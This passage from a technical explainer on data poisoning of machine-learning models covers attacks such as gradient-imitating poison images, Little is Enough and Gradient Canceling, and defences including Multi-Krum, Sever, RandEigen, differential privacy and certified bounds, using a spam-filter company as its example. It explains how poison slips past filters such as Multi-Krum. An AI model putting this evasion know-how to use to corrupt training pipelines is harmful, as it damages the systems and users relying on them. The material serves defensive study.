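If having many parameters helps the attacker, the trainer can discard features. Hoang tested this on artificial data with 5,000 honest examples. The true model had 5,000 parameters for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression, and the k-th parameter was 1/√k, so the early features mattered most. The trainer kept only the first d features.

These experiments used the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which the theorem does not cover. Hoang avoided the geometric median because standard algorithms only approximate it. An attacker can increase the approximation error by sending huge vectors. If the trainer requires a fixed accuracy, the attacker can make the calculation arbitrarily slow.

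In every test, adding features first reduced the poisoned model's error, then increased it until the model was worse than one with all parameters at zero. The best number of features fell as the amount of poison increased. Two poisoned gradients among 5,002 seriously harmed linear regression trained with the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median was more robust, but less than 1% poison still did serious harm, even to logistic regression with 1,000 parameters. The median also left some error without poison, because the median of the gradients differs from their mean.

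The set-up favours discarding features, because the trainer already knows which features matter most and the first 500 of the 5,000 account for three quarters of the sum of the squared true parameters. A company that has to rank features from poisoned data may discard the wrong ones. At the other extreme, clean data barely determine a model with as many parameters as honest examples, which probably explains part of the damage from two poisoned gradients.

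Hoang repeated the test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, passing each image through a layer of fixed random weights and training a linear classifier on the outputs. The classifiers had up to more than 30,000 parameters. With one or two poisoned gradients in each batch of 1,000, the error again fell at first and then rose steeply as the classifier grew.

In all these tests, the attacker sent gradients instead of examples, and recomputed them at every step to point away from the true model or to raise the loss. In the artificial tests, the attacker also multiplied the difference between the current and true models by 1,000. In linear regression, for any gradient there is a data point that produces it, so the results also apply to an attacker who can submit new data at each step. For the classifiers, there may be no example that produces the gradient the attacker sent. The experiments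 therefore don't show that a fixed set of poisoned images would do the same damage.

Hoang also suggests averaging the gradients of each source's examples, then combining these averages with a robust rule. The average over an honest source's many examples is more informative than the gradient of a single example, and an attacker gains nothing by sending more data from the same source. Hoang conjectures, without proof, that if every honest source supplies m examples, the attack needs roughly m times as many parameters to work, where H and P now count sources. For the spam company, 30 emails from one stranger would count as one poisoned source instead of 30. This helps only if the company can verify who sent each email, since an attacker with 30 accounts would still count as 30 sources.

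## How robust aggregation performs when neural networks are trained

An attacker who can only submit data has less control over a neural network than over a linear regression, because images can produce only some of the network's possible gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to vary, while even a small network for classifying such images has 1.6 million parameters, with one gradient entry per parameter. The attacker would need more than 520 images just to match that number, and the network's non-linear layers put further gradients out of reach. Experiments are needed to determine whether the gradients that images can produce are harmful enough for an attack to work.

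### Images that imitate a harmful gradient

Bouaziz and colleagues ran such experiments by adapting a privacy attack called gradient inversion. In distributed learning, an eavesdropper who sees a participant's gradient can try to reconstruct the private images behind it by adjusting made-up images until they produce the same gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues used this search to find images whose gradient imitates a harmful one. Unlike the eavesdropper, whose target gradient came from real images, the poisoner cannot be sure that any images would produce the harmful gradient.

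Their per-step attacker, introduced earlier, also knows the optimiser and the aggregation rule and has other images from the same source as the training data. At every training step, the attacker does the following:

1. Estimate the clean gradients by computing the gradients of these other images at the current weights.
2. Work out a harmful gradient.
3. Adjust the poison images until their average gradient resembles it as closely as possible, keeping every pixel between 0 and 255.
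4. Add the images to the clean batch, up to a fixed share.

The researchers tried three harmful gradients from earlier work on distributed learning. In gradient ascent, the poison makes the average gradient of the whole batch point away from the clean one, so training raises the loss. In the orthogonal attack, the poison makes the average perpendicular to the clean gradient, so training stalls. In Little is Enough, the attacker subtracts z standard deviations from every entry of the average clean gradient, choosing z to move the aggregate as far as possible.

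### SGD collapses but Adam only slows down

Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes, with four runs in each setting. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with averaging, three of the four runs diverged when images imitating the Little is Enough attack made up 1% of each batch. All the images had valid pixel values. At the same share, images imitating the other two attacks slowed training slightly at most.

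The difference probably comes from gradient length. Under plain averaging, a larger z always moves the average further, so an attacker using Little is Enough looks for images with very long gradients, which make SGD take long steps. The other two attacks match only the gradient's direction.

Adam, another common optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so a sudden large gradient can't move the parameters nearly as far. Under Adam, the poison images slowed training, but none made it collapse. The table gives the number of passes before the network reached its best validation accuracy, with that accuracy in brackets.

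| Poison in each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) |
| 1% | 5 (66.4%) | 5 (66.4%) | 6 (66.3%) |
| 5% | 7 (66.5%) | 7 (65.3%) | 7 (66.3%) |
| 10% | 19 (63.6%) | 14 (63.9%) | 10 (65.7%) |
| 20% | 34 (61.2%) | 17 (62.5%) | 22 (62.1%) |

A delay can be expensive when training a large model, even if the final accuracy is acceptable. Adam also does not protect a network by itself. When the attackers could send gradients directly, all three attacks held the network trained with Adam at about 10% accuracy with only 1% malicious gradients, which is chance level for ten classes. The poison images did not have this effect because they could not reproduce those gradients closely enough.

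Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were also vulnerable when trained with an Adam-like optimiser, but the attacks succeeded less often and needed more poison. The ranking of the attacks also changed, as Little is Enough only slowed the transformers' training, while gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack could make the models useless when the share of poison was high enough.

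Bouaziz and colleagues then varied which images the attacker could submit to the convolutional network under SGD. The attack did the most damage with unrestricted pixel values, less with valid ones, and least when every poison image had to stay very close to a real one. Stopping training at the best validation accuracy also limited the damage.

### How much stronger this attacker is

Attackers who must choose all their poison before training starts have done far less damage. Gradient Canceling and the metagradient attack, described earlier, each lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 14 points with about 3% poison, leaving it well above chance. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough.

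The share of poison in a batch also understates how much material the per-step attacker supplies. If a trainer passes over 40,000 clean images 50 times, an attacker who adds 1% of fresh poison to every batch submits about 20,000 different images. A one-time attacker with the same share submits about 400, and the same images appear in every pass. The per-step attacker can also fit each image to the model's current weights.

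Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now and list the assumptions that later work should relax: the attacker's access to the weights, number of interventions, and supply of images from the same source. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that increasing this supply beyond a certain size made little difference. This attack threatens the spam company only if the company keeps updating a network on user reports and an attacker can obtain each new version.

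### Multi-Krum, and why poison can pass it

Multi-Krum is an aggregation rule that averages only the gradients lying close to many others. The trainer sets f, the share of malicious gradients the rule should tolerate. With 100 gradients and f = 0.1, the rule works as follows:

1. For each gradient, find the 88 others closest to it (100 × 0.9, minus 2) and add up the squared distances to them.
2. Keep the 88 gradients with the smallest totals.
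3. Average those and ignore the rest.

A gradient that points the wrong way or is far too long has a large total, so the rule drops it. But Little is Enough exploits the scatter among honest gradients. Let V be the variance of the honest gradients, summed over their entries. The squared distance between two honest gradients then averages 2V. If a malicious gradient is z standard deviations from the mean in every entry, its squared distance from an honest one averages (1 + z²)·V. When z is 0.5, this is 1.25V, so the malicious gradient is typically closer to the honest ones than they are to one another.

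Each malicious gradient does little harm by itself. If five of them are among the 88 that Multi-Krum keeps, they move the average by about 0.03·√V, while random variation in an average of 88 honest gradients is about 0.11·√V. But the malicious gradients push every parameter upwards at every step, whereas the random variation changes direction from batch to batch.

Poison images can exploit the same weakness. The table shows the percentage of these images that Multi-Krum kept with f = 0.1, averaged over whole training runs under SGD.

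| Attack imitated | 1% poison | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 91 |
| Orthogonal | 0 | 0.03 | 18 | 85 |
| Little is Enough | 92 | 91 | 97 | 87 |

Multi-Krum works well against the first two attacks until the share of poison exceeds the f it was set for, and then it lets nearly all the poison through. It hardly filters the images made by Little is Enough, which sharply reduced the network's accuracy at 5% poison.

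Some attacks failed even though Multi-Krum kept most of their images. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that the rule makes training more robust overall but slightly reduces accuracy. They tested it only with SGD, so their results don't show how well it works with Adam.

### Sever: removing examples with outlying gradients

Multi-Krum compares distances in all directions at once, so it can miss a small shift in every entry. Sever, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, instead computes the gradient of every training example, finds the single direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the examples that lie farthest out along it.

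Lu and colleagues tested Sever against Gradient Canceling on MNIST. They set the number of examples Sever removed to match the poisoning ratio, which a real defender would have to guess. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, without and then with Sever.

| Model | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.8 → 12.8 | 63.8 → 59.8 | 67.0 → 65.0 |
| Three-layer network | 6.1 → 3.2 | 9.8 → 7.7 | 12.1 → 10.0 |
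| Convolutional network | 9.6 → 5.6 | 20.1 → 16.6 | 23.8 → 21.1 |
| Convolutional network, poison clipped to the clean range | 5.9 → 4.4 | 12.5 → 11.3 | 13.3 → 12.5 |

At 3% poison, Sever removed 42% to 47% of the damage from the unclipped attack, but at 10% it removed only 6% for logistic regression and about a fifth for the networks. It did better than two other defences in the same tests. For logistic regression at 3% poison, removing the most influential training examples recovered 0.8 points, and training on randomly perturbed copies of the data recovered 0.2 points.

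More poison weakens the defence because the attacker can make each poison point less extreme. To balance the clean gradient g, the poison gradients have to average −g/ε, which is 33 times as long as g at ε = 0.03, 10 times as long at 0.1 and the same length at 1.

When the clean and poison gradients balance exactly, the gap between their averages adds ‖g‖²/ε to the variance along g, where ε is the poisoning ratio. Sever uses this added variance to detect the poison, and raising ε from 0.03 to 1 cuts it from 33·‖g‖² to ‖g‖². Once it is smaller than the natural variation of the clean gradients in some other direction, Sever filters along that direction and removes clean examples. At ε = 1, the averages of the clean and poison gradients are also equally far from the overall average of zero, so distance from it no longer identifies the poison.

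Gradient Canceling is not designed to evade Sever. An attacker who expected Sever could limit the length of each poison gradient during the search, so these results may overstate how well Sever protects a model.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A trainer can also limit the influence of every example without deciding which ones are suspicious. Differentially private SGD, designed to protect the privacy of training data, clips each example's gradient to a norm of at most Δ, averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise. At each full-batch step, 30 poison emails among 1,030 then contribute at most 0.029·Δ to the average, however extreme they are.

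*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) proposed gradient shaping as a general defence. In its experiments, the defence made models more robust to indiscriminate attacks, even with too little noise to give meaningful privacy. It also reduced the effect of worst-case targeted attacks and made attacks with several poison points harder. It failed only against one strong indiscriminate attack, described in the paper as unrealistic.

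Later evidence was less favourable. As described earlier, differentially private training defended against gradient matching only by greatly reducing accuracy. The many slightly altered images in that attack all push the model's parameters in one direction, and clipping does little to their gradients because these are of ordinary length. The added noise doesn't cancel the push either, because over 10,000 steps a constant push adds up to 10,000 times its single-step size, while independent noise adds up to only about 100 times.

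The 2020 study also came before Gradient Canceling and the metagradient attack, so its results don't show how well the defence would work against the strongest indiscriminate attacks on networks. The noise also makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage using privacy-based arguments.

### RandEigen: filtering at the scale of a network

Filters that search for a suspicious direction used to be too slow for networks, since the usual calculation needs a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, introduced a faster one called RandEigen. At each training step, it does the following:

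1. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens a gradient of 134 million entries to about 1,900 while roughly preserving the distances between gradients.
2. Find the direction in which the shortened gradients vary most.
3. Remove gradients at random, with a probability proportional to their distance from the average along that direction. The farthest one always goes.
4. Repeat until the largest variance stops changing or the rule reaches a limit on rounds or removals, then average the surviving gradients at full length.

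Unlike RandEigen, older filters stop when the variance falls below a threshold, which the trainer has to estimate from clean data. An attacker who knows the threshold can place the poison just under it.

#### The guarantee

The bias of an aggregation rule is the distance between its output and the average of the clean gradients. Lee and colleagues prove that RandEigen's expected bias is at most

√20·(2/s + 2) × (standard deviation of the clean gradients in their widest direction)

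where s is the assumed share of poison in the whole batch and can be at most 1/12. The number of parameters does not appear in this factor. For the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, the corresponding factor grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 512 for the small image networks in the study and about 11,600 for its language model.

The guarantee is still very loose. It allows a shift of up to 188 standard deviations at every step with 5% poison and 903 with 1%, even though less poison can't do more harm. A trainer who expects less poison can still assume a share of 1/12, which lowers the limit to 116, but a shift that large at every step could ruin any model. The proof therefore rules out only unlimited bias, and the evidence for using RandEigen comes from the experiments.

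#### Running cost and test results

With 100 gradients from a small image network, RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per step. Practical versions of two older filters took 32 to 42 seconds, and a plain average took less than 0.01 seconds. At 2.5 seconds per step, RandEigen adds about seven hours to a training run of 10,000 steps. The trainer also has to store each gradient separately until the filter has run. For 100 examples and a network of 10 million parameters, that takes about 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bytes per number.

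Most of the tests simulated federated learning, in which malicious participants send gradients directly. When 20% of participants were malicious, an attack designed to defeat the older filters left an MNIST network at 10% accuracy under plain averaging and about the same under those filters. With RandEigen, the network reached 93.4%. RandEigen kept working with up to about a third of participants malicious, a much larger share than its proof covers.

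For data poisoning, Lee and colleagues report two attacks, both targeted and both on MNIST, with less than 5% poison.

| Attack | Success without → with RandEigen | Accuracy without → with RandEigen |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 87.0% → 4.2% | 94.0% → 93.1% |
| Subpopulation attack | 93.0% → 3.1% | 92.7% → 92.5% |

(A subpopulation attack makes the model misclassify one group of similar inputs.) These are large improvements for a small loss of accuracy, and much better than the results of differentially private training against gradient matching on harder images. In both cases the poison gradients differed clearly from the clean ones, and neither attacker tried to avoid that. The attack on the older filters exploited their thresholds, not any weakness of RandEigen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might reach its goal while biasing each step only slightly. The tests also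 did not include Gradient Canceling, metagradient attacks or the poison images of Bouaziz and colleagues, so it is unknown how well the defence works against indiscriminate data poisoning.

### Choosing a rule and watching it

If the spam company replaces its logistic filter with a neural network, its simplest protection is to collect all the emails first, freeze the set, and keep the weights private until training ends. This doesn't require robust aggregation. It prevents an attacker from fitting new poison to each training step, the only method that made a network collapse with 1% poison in these studies.

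If the company can store a separate gradient for every example in a batch, RandEigen is the most promising rule to try, though the evidence for it is narrow. Multi-Krum has a known weakness that an attacker can exploit with poison images. If separate gradients take too much memory, the company can process the examples one at a time, clip each gradient and add it to a running total. Adam is a sensible choice with any of these rules because it limits the effect of a single long gradient. Lee and colleagues say that RandEigen can work with Adam.

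The assumed share of poison should be higher than the average share, because random batches vary. The strangers' 30 emails make up 2.9% of the company's 1,030, but a little over 1% of 32-email batches will contain four or more of them, which is more than 10% of the batch. Larger batches vary less. Setting the share far too high wastes data. For example, Multi-Krum with f = 0.4 discards 42 of every 100 gradients even when none are poisoned. A company that can't count its untrusted examples has to guess. Lee and colleagues regard poisoning 1% to 5% of a training set as practical. Bouaziz and colleagues point to estimates that 5% to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots, and advise assuming much more than a fraction of a percent.

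Without an attack, RandEigen reduced accuracy by at most 2 points in every test. The largest drop, from 94.5% to 92.5%, was in a language model that classified film reviews. Average accuracy may hide a larger drop on rare kinds of email, whose gradients can look like outliers even when they aren't poisoned, so the company should measure accuracy on those separately.

Several signs suggest that a rule is failing:

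- The network takes many more passes to reach its best accuracy on trusted emails than it does when trained on trusted emails alone. In the Adam experiments, this delay became obvious before the accuracy fell much.
- The loss on trusted emails suddenly jumps. The company should save the weights regularly so that it can return to an earlier version.
- The rule keeps the strangers' emails more often than the trusted ones. Multi-Krum with f = 0.1 keeps less than 90% of all gradients, but it kept 91% to 97% of the images imitating Little is Enough when they made up at most 10% of the batch.
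- The strangers' emails that survive the filter have an average gradient that keeps pointing in the same direction, away from that of the trusted emails.

A targeted attack may show none of these signs. To test for one, the company has to attack its own network with the aggregation rule on, using poisoned data designed to get past the rule, and check how the network handles the particular emails the company cares about.

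## How to prove a limit on the damage

A filter that survives every attack the company tries may still fail against a stronger one, as the metagradient results showed for networks. A certificate covers every set of poisoned data within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The worst-case damage within that budget lies between the damage done by the best attack found and the limit the certificate proves.

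### A bound for linear classifiers, with an attack to match

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a trainer who discards every example outside a fixed set of permitted points. The trainer then fits a linear classifier with a convex loss, keeping the norm of its parameter vector at or below ρ. The earlier inequality for norm bounds then holds for every permitted model θ, with the worst permitted point in place of the actual poison:

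clean loss of the poisoned model ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any permitted point)

The task is to find the θ that gives the lowest limit:

1. Start with all parameters at zero.
2. Find the permitted point on which the current model has the largest loss.
3. Compute the right-hand side of the inequality and keep the lowest value so far.
4. Change the parameters to reduce the right-hand side, and scale them back if their norm exceeds ρ.
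5. Repeat from step 2, once for each poison point in the budget.

The points found in step 2 also form an attack. Training on them together with the clean data gives a total loss that the attacker can cause, and step 3 gives an upper limit on the total loss from any attack. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the two is at most the average regret of the search, which shrinks as the number of poison points grows.

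The norm bound ρ restricts the search to a ball, and a smaller ball gives a smaller guaranteed gap. The bound also helps keep the loss on new data close to the loss on the training data, which the certificate assumes. But a tight bound may exclude the best θ. Suppose a model has one feature with weight w and no bias, label times feature is 1 for every clean example, and the trainer permits features up to 2 in size. With the hinge loss and 3% poison, w = 1 gives a limit of 0 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.09. If ρ is 0.5, the best available limit is 0.5 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.56.

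A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a loss of 0.09 means at most 9% of the clean examples are misclassified. The matching attack places all the poison at −2. Training on the mix still ends at w = 1 with a total loss of exactly 0.09, but all of that loss falls on the poison, and the model classifies every clean example correctly. Even when the attack matches the bound, the company has to measure the retrained model's error on clean data.

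For a logistic filter, the company can use the same bound but must convert it to an error rate differently. A misclassified email has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so a certified average loss of 0.2 means at most 29% of the emails are misclassified.

### Results with trusted and poisoned filters

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that uses the true centre of each class and discards points too far from it. They added 30% poison to two image datasets, the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST and photographs of dogs and fish. None of their attacks raised a support vector machine's test error above 4%, and the certified upper limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more ways to build harmful points that pass the filter.

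A real trainer usually has to estimate the class centres from data that may include poison. With up to 5% poison, the researchers could still certify both image tasks. With 30%, the attacker could change which points the filter accepted by shifting the estimated centres, and this raised the error on the digits to 40%. The spam company can avoid this by computing the centres from its 1,000 trusted emails alone.

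These certificates are approximate because they assume that the training set is large enough to represent new data and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter to the model. They also limit only the average loss, so if a certificate allows 9% of emails to be misclassified, a particular email could be among them.

### Why some data sets resist poisoning

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* compares four leading attacks on undefended linear classifiers. At 3% poison, the attacks usually did similar damage to the same data set, but it varied greatly between data sets. The test error of a support vector machine rose by less than 4 percentage points on the digit pairs 1–7 and 6–9, by about 9 on dogs and fish, and by over 30 on the Enron emails.

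The initial error did not explain the difference. When the researchers made the task easier by removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the clean decision boundary, the attacks still raised the error by over 30 points. The researchers instead identified three properties, each measured along the direction in which the classifier separates the classes: the distance between the classes, the spread within each class, and the size of the set of permitted poison points. They proved that these properties determine how well an optimal attack can do on bell-shaped data, and derived an upper bound for other distributions.

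The inequality above shows how each property matters. In the table, the two classes have bell-shaped distributions centred at equal distances on either side of zero. The last column gives the best limit on the error that can be derived from the hinge loss at 3% poison. The values are calculations for this example, not results from the study.

| Distance of class centre from zero | Standard deviation | Largest permitted feature | Limit on error |
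|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 53% |

When the classes are compact and far apart, a parameter vector with a small norm fits the clean data well. The guarantee is then strongest if no permitted point has a large norm.

The company can change all three properties by choosing better features or a stricter filter. It should also compare any rise in error with the filter's normal error. A rise of 3 points is small compared with the Enron result, but it would quadruple the mistakes of a filter that is normally wrong 1% of the time.

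### Following every possible training run

For neural networks, comparing losses does not work in the same way, because training may not find the model with the lowest loss. *Abstract Gradient Training* follows the training run itself. At every step, it keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could cause. The intervals together form a box, which starts as a single point because everyone knows the initial parameters. Suppose that the attacker may replace up to n examples in a batch. Each training step then works as follows:

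1. Pass each example through the network using intervals instead of numbers, to get a range for every output.
2. Work backwards through the network to get a range for every entry of the example's gradient.
3. For each entry, find the highest possible average by dropping the n examples with the lowest upper limits and adding n poison gradients at the largest permitted value. Find the lowest possible average in the same way.
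4. Subtract the learning rate times the highest average from the lower end of the parameter's interval, and the learning rate times the lowest average from the upper end.

After training, the company passes a test email through the network with the final box of parameters. If every model in the box gives the same answer, no permitted attack can change it.

Step 3 requires a limit on the size of each gradient entry, because a replacement example with unbounded features could have an arbitrarily large gradient and make the interval infinite. The trainer therefore clips every entry of every gradient to between −κ and κ, and must do so in the real training run too. Clipping is unnecessary if the attacker can only make bounded changes to existing examples, since those bounds already limit the gradients.

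#### One step with small numbers

Suppose a trainer estimates a mean from the measurements 0, 1, 1 and 2, starting at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and κ = 2. The attacker may replace one measurement. The gradient for a measurement z is w − z, so the clean gradients are 0, −1, −1 and −2. They average −1, so one step of ordinary training moves w to 0.5.

The highest average comes from replacing the gradient −2 with +2, which gives (0 − 1 − 1 + 2)/4 = 0. The lowest comes from replacing 0 with −2, which gives (−2 − 1 − 1 − 2)/4 = −1.5. After one step, w therefore lies between 0 and 0.75, and an attacker can reach both endpoints.

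At the second step, the gradient of the measurement 0 can be anywhere from 0 to 0.75, because w can be anywhere in that range. The gradient of each 1 lies between −1 and −0.25, and the gradient of the 2 lies between −2 and −1.25. The highest average is now (0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 2)/4 = 0.56, and the lowest is still −1.5.

| | Clean training | True range under attack | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
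| After step 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 |
| After step 2 | 0.75 | 0 to 1.22 | −0.28 to 1.5 |

The calculated interval is too wide because it combines the lowest starting point, w = 0, with a gradient that occurs only at the highest, w = 0.75. The gradients pull a high w back down. However long this training runs, the true range stays within 0 to 2, but the calculated interval widens at every step.

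The method also lets the attacker choose a different worst set of n examples for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. It also allows n new replacements in every batch. This makes the result looser, but the guarantee then covers an attacker who watches training and changes the poison at each step.

#### What it can certify

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues report that the method works best with large batches and few passes over the data, and that wider and deeper networks get weaker guarantees. On household electricity data, they certified useful limits on the error of a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch.

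For larger networks, they assumed most of the layers had already been trained on trustworthy data. In one test, they retrained only the final dense layer of a small convolutional network for retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 scans. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 labels in each batch could be wrong. They also certified limits for a steering network when up to 300 training labels could be slightly wrong, again retraining only the dense layers.

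The calculation typically adds less than a twofold overhead to training, but the intervals it gives can be very loose. On a toy data set of 128 points, with a ten-parameter model and one flipped label, the interval widths added up to 340. An exact calculation gave a total of 15.3, but took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds.

The certificate applies to one set of initial parameters and one data order. It also holds only if poison cannot affect settings such as the learning rate. If the company tunes its penalty after the strangers' emails arrive, as recommended earlier, a certificate for one fixed penalty doesn't cover the whole procedure. The company would need a separate certificate for each penalty it might choose.

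### Computing the worst attack exactly

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) avoids the widening by treating the attack, the training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. In a mixed-integer program, some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. Here, each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes that example and 0 if not, and these variables can add up to at most n. Further equations describe every prediction, gradient and parameter update. The solver then looks for the changes that cause the most test errors.

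As it searches, the solver keeps track of the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. It tightens the limit by dividing the possible attacks into groups and ruling out those that cannot do more damage than the best attack found. If the limit falls to the damage done by that attack, the company has proof that no attack can do more. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

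With an exact answer, the company can tell whether a weak result is due to a poor attack or a loose proof, and can see what the worst attack looks like. In a regression on diabetes data, the strongest attack changed 50 of the 320 labels so that the training loss kept oscillating.

So far, the method is practical only for very small problems. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues used single-layer linear models, between 80 and 320 training examples, and a one-hour limit per problem. On 100 points with nine features, the solver could prove that an attack was optimal only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. However, the looser methods that follow training step by step certified 0% accuracy in all these tests, so only the exact method gave a useful guarantee.

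### Voting over separate parts of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence by Levine and Feizi, changes the training procedure to make a limit easy to prove. The trainer divides the data into k separate parts and trains a model on each, and the models vote on every prediction. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part by its content, so adding a poison example affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

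Each added poison example can change at most one vote, which can reduce the winner's lead by two because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. If the lead is more than twice the number of added poison examples, the prediction can't change. The proof applies to any kind of model and any poison, however extreme.

With 30 poison emails, the spam company needs a lead of more than 60 votes. If it trains 100 filters, at least 81 must give the same answer, and each has only about ten emails to train on. With so little data, the filters would probably be poor, so the method suits much larger data sets.

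Lu and colleagues tested it on MNIST against Gradient Canceling at ε = 0.008. They report how many percentage points of accuracy the attack removed, and the table converts these drops into accuracies. The conversion assumes that they measured each drop from the same system's accuracy without poison, because otherwise the attack would have made the networks' voting systems more accurate than they were on clean data.

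| Model | Parts | Clean accuracy, one model → vote | Accuracy under attack, one model → vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,200 | 92.4% → 91.3% | 84.1% → 86.7% |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 92.4% → 90.0% | 84.1% → 85.8% |
| Three-layer network | 1,200 | 98.0% → 94.7% | 95.8% → 93.4% |
| Three-layer network | 3,000 | 98.0% → 92.4% | 95.8% → 91.2% |
| Convolutional network | 1,200 | 99.1% → 95.5% | 96.4% → 93.9% |
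| Convolutional network | 3,000 | 99.1% → 93.2% | 96.4% → 91.6% |

Voting roughly halved the damage from the attack in every case, but for the networks it reduced accuracy by more than it saved, so an undefended network under attack was still more accurate than the voting system. The trainer does gain a proof, which also covers stronger attacks. For the convolutional network with 3,000 parts, it guarantees that the system classifies 50% of the test images correctly whatever the poison.

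The main drawback is having to train so many models. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues estimate that training an ensemble of 3,000 models on MNIST would take about 20 hours, while their own method took a few seconds for a small model. In their comparison, which covered attacks that only flip labels, voting gave the stronger guarantee at every attack budget tested.

### Limits from differential privacy

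Training is differentially private if changing one example can only slightly change the probability of any outcome. The earlier evidence on clipping gradients and adding noise came from particular attacks, but a privacy guarantee can be used to prove a limit on the damage from any attack.

Let α be the privacy parameter (usually written ε, which here means the poisoning ratio). In the simplest version, one changed example can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^α. Applying this once for each of P poison examples gives

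chance of a mistake with poison ≤ e^(P·α) × chance without poison

Suppose the company's private training procedure has a 1% chance of producing a filter that misclassifies a certain email. With 30 poison emails, that chance can rise to at most 1.35% if α is 0.01, and to about 20% if α is 0.1. At α = 1, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The company therefore needs a very small α, which usually requires enough noise to make the filter less accurate.

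Most practical methods also allow the guarantee for one changed example to fail with a small probability δ. For 30 poison emails and α = 0.1, this raises the limit by at most about 181·δ, or 0.2 percentage points if δ is one in 100,000.

Unlike the other certificates, this one concerns probabilities over the random noise in training. A company that trains several filters and picks one using the poisoned data has to include that choice in its privacy calculation. The bound also doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so it can greatly overestimate the damage when the trainer accepts only ordinary examples.

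### Choosing a certificate

| Method | Threat covered | Tightness | Cost | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Added points that pass a fixed filter | Often close for total loss, looser for clean errors | Low | Depends on the filter |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Changed or replaced examples, even new ones in each batch | Loose, worse for long runs | Less than twofold overhead | Depends on clipping |
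| Mixed-integer program | Changed or replaced examples, fixed before training | Exact if the solver finishes | An hour or more for about 100 examples | None |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Any added or changed examples | About half of MNIST images at ε = 0.008 | Up to thousands of models | 1 to 6 points on MNIST |
| Differential privacy | Any added or changed examples | Weakens exponentially with the amount of poison | One noisy training run | Often large |

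For its linear filter, the company should start with the linear bound, because it takes little compute and the trusted emails provide a fixed filter. To protect a particular email, the company needs one of the other methods. Abstract Gradient Training is worth trying if the company retrains only the last layers of a network. Voting is worth trying if the company has enough data for each part to produce a good model.

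### Reporting the gap

These examples show the best attack next to the best proof:

| System and budget | Error under the best attack tested | Certified limit on error |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7, filter with true centres, 30% poison | At most 4% | 7% |
| Dogs and fish, same filter and budget | At most 4% | 10% |
| MNIST, vote of 3,000 convolutional networks, 0.8% poison | 8% | 50% |

Better attacks or better proofs could change the worst-case estimate for the digits only slightly, but the worst case for the voting system could be anywhere between 8% and 50%. Gradient Canceling targets a single model, so the next step is to design an attack against the whole vote. If that stronger attack still does little damage, the proof is probably loose, but the company can only promise the certified figure.

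The two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same training procedure, poisoning ratio and permitted points. They must also measure the same thing, so the company must first convert a limit on the loss into a limit on the error. If the method assumes a fixed seed, the attack must use that seed too. If an attack does more damage than the certificate allows, either an assumption is false or the code has a bug, and the company should withdraw the certificate until it knows which.
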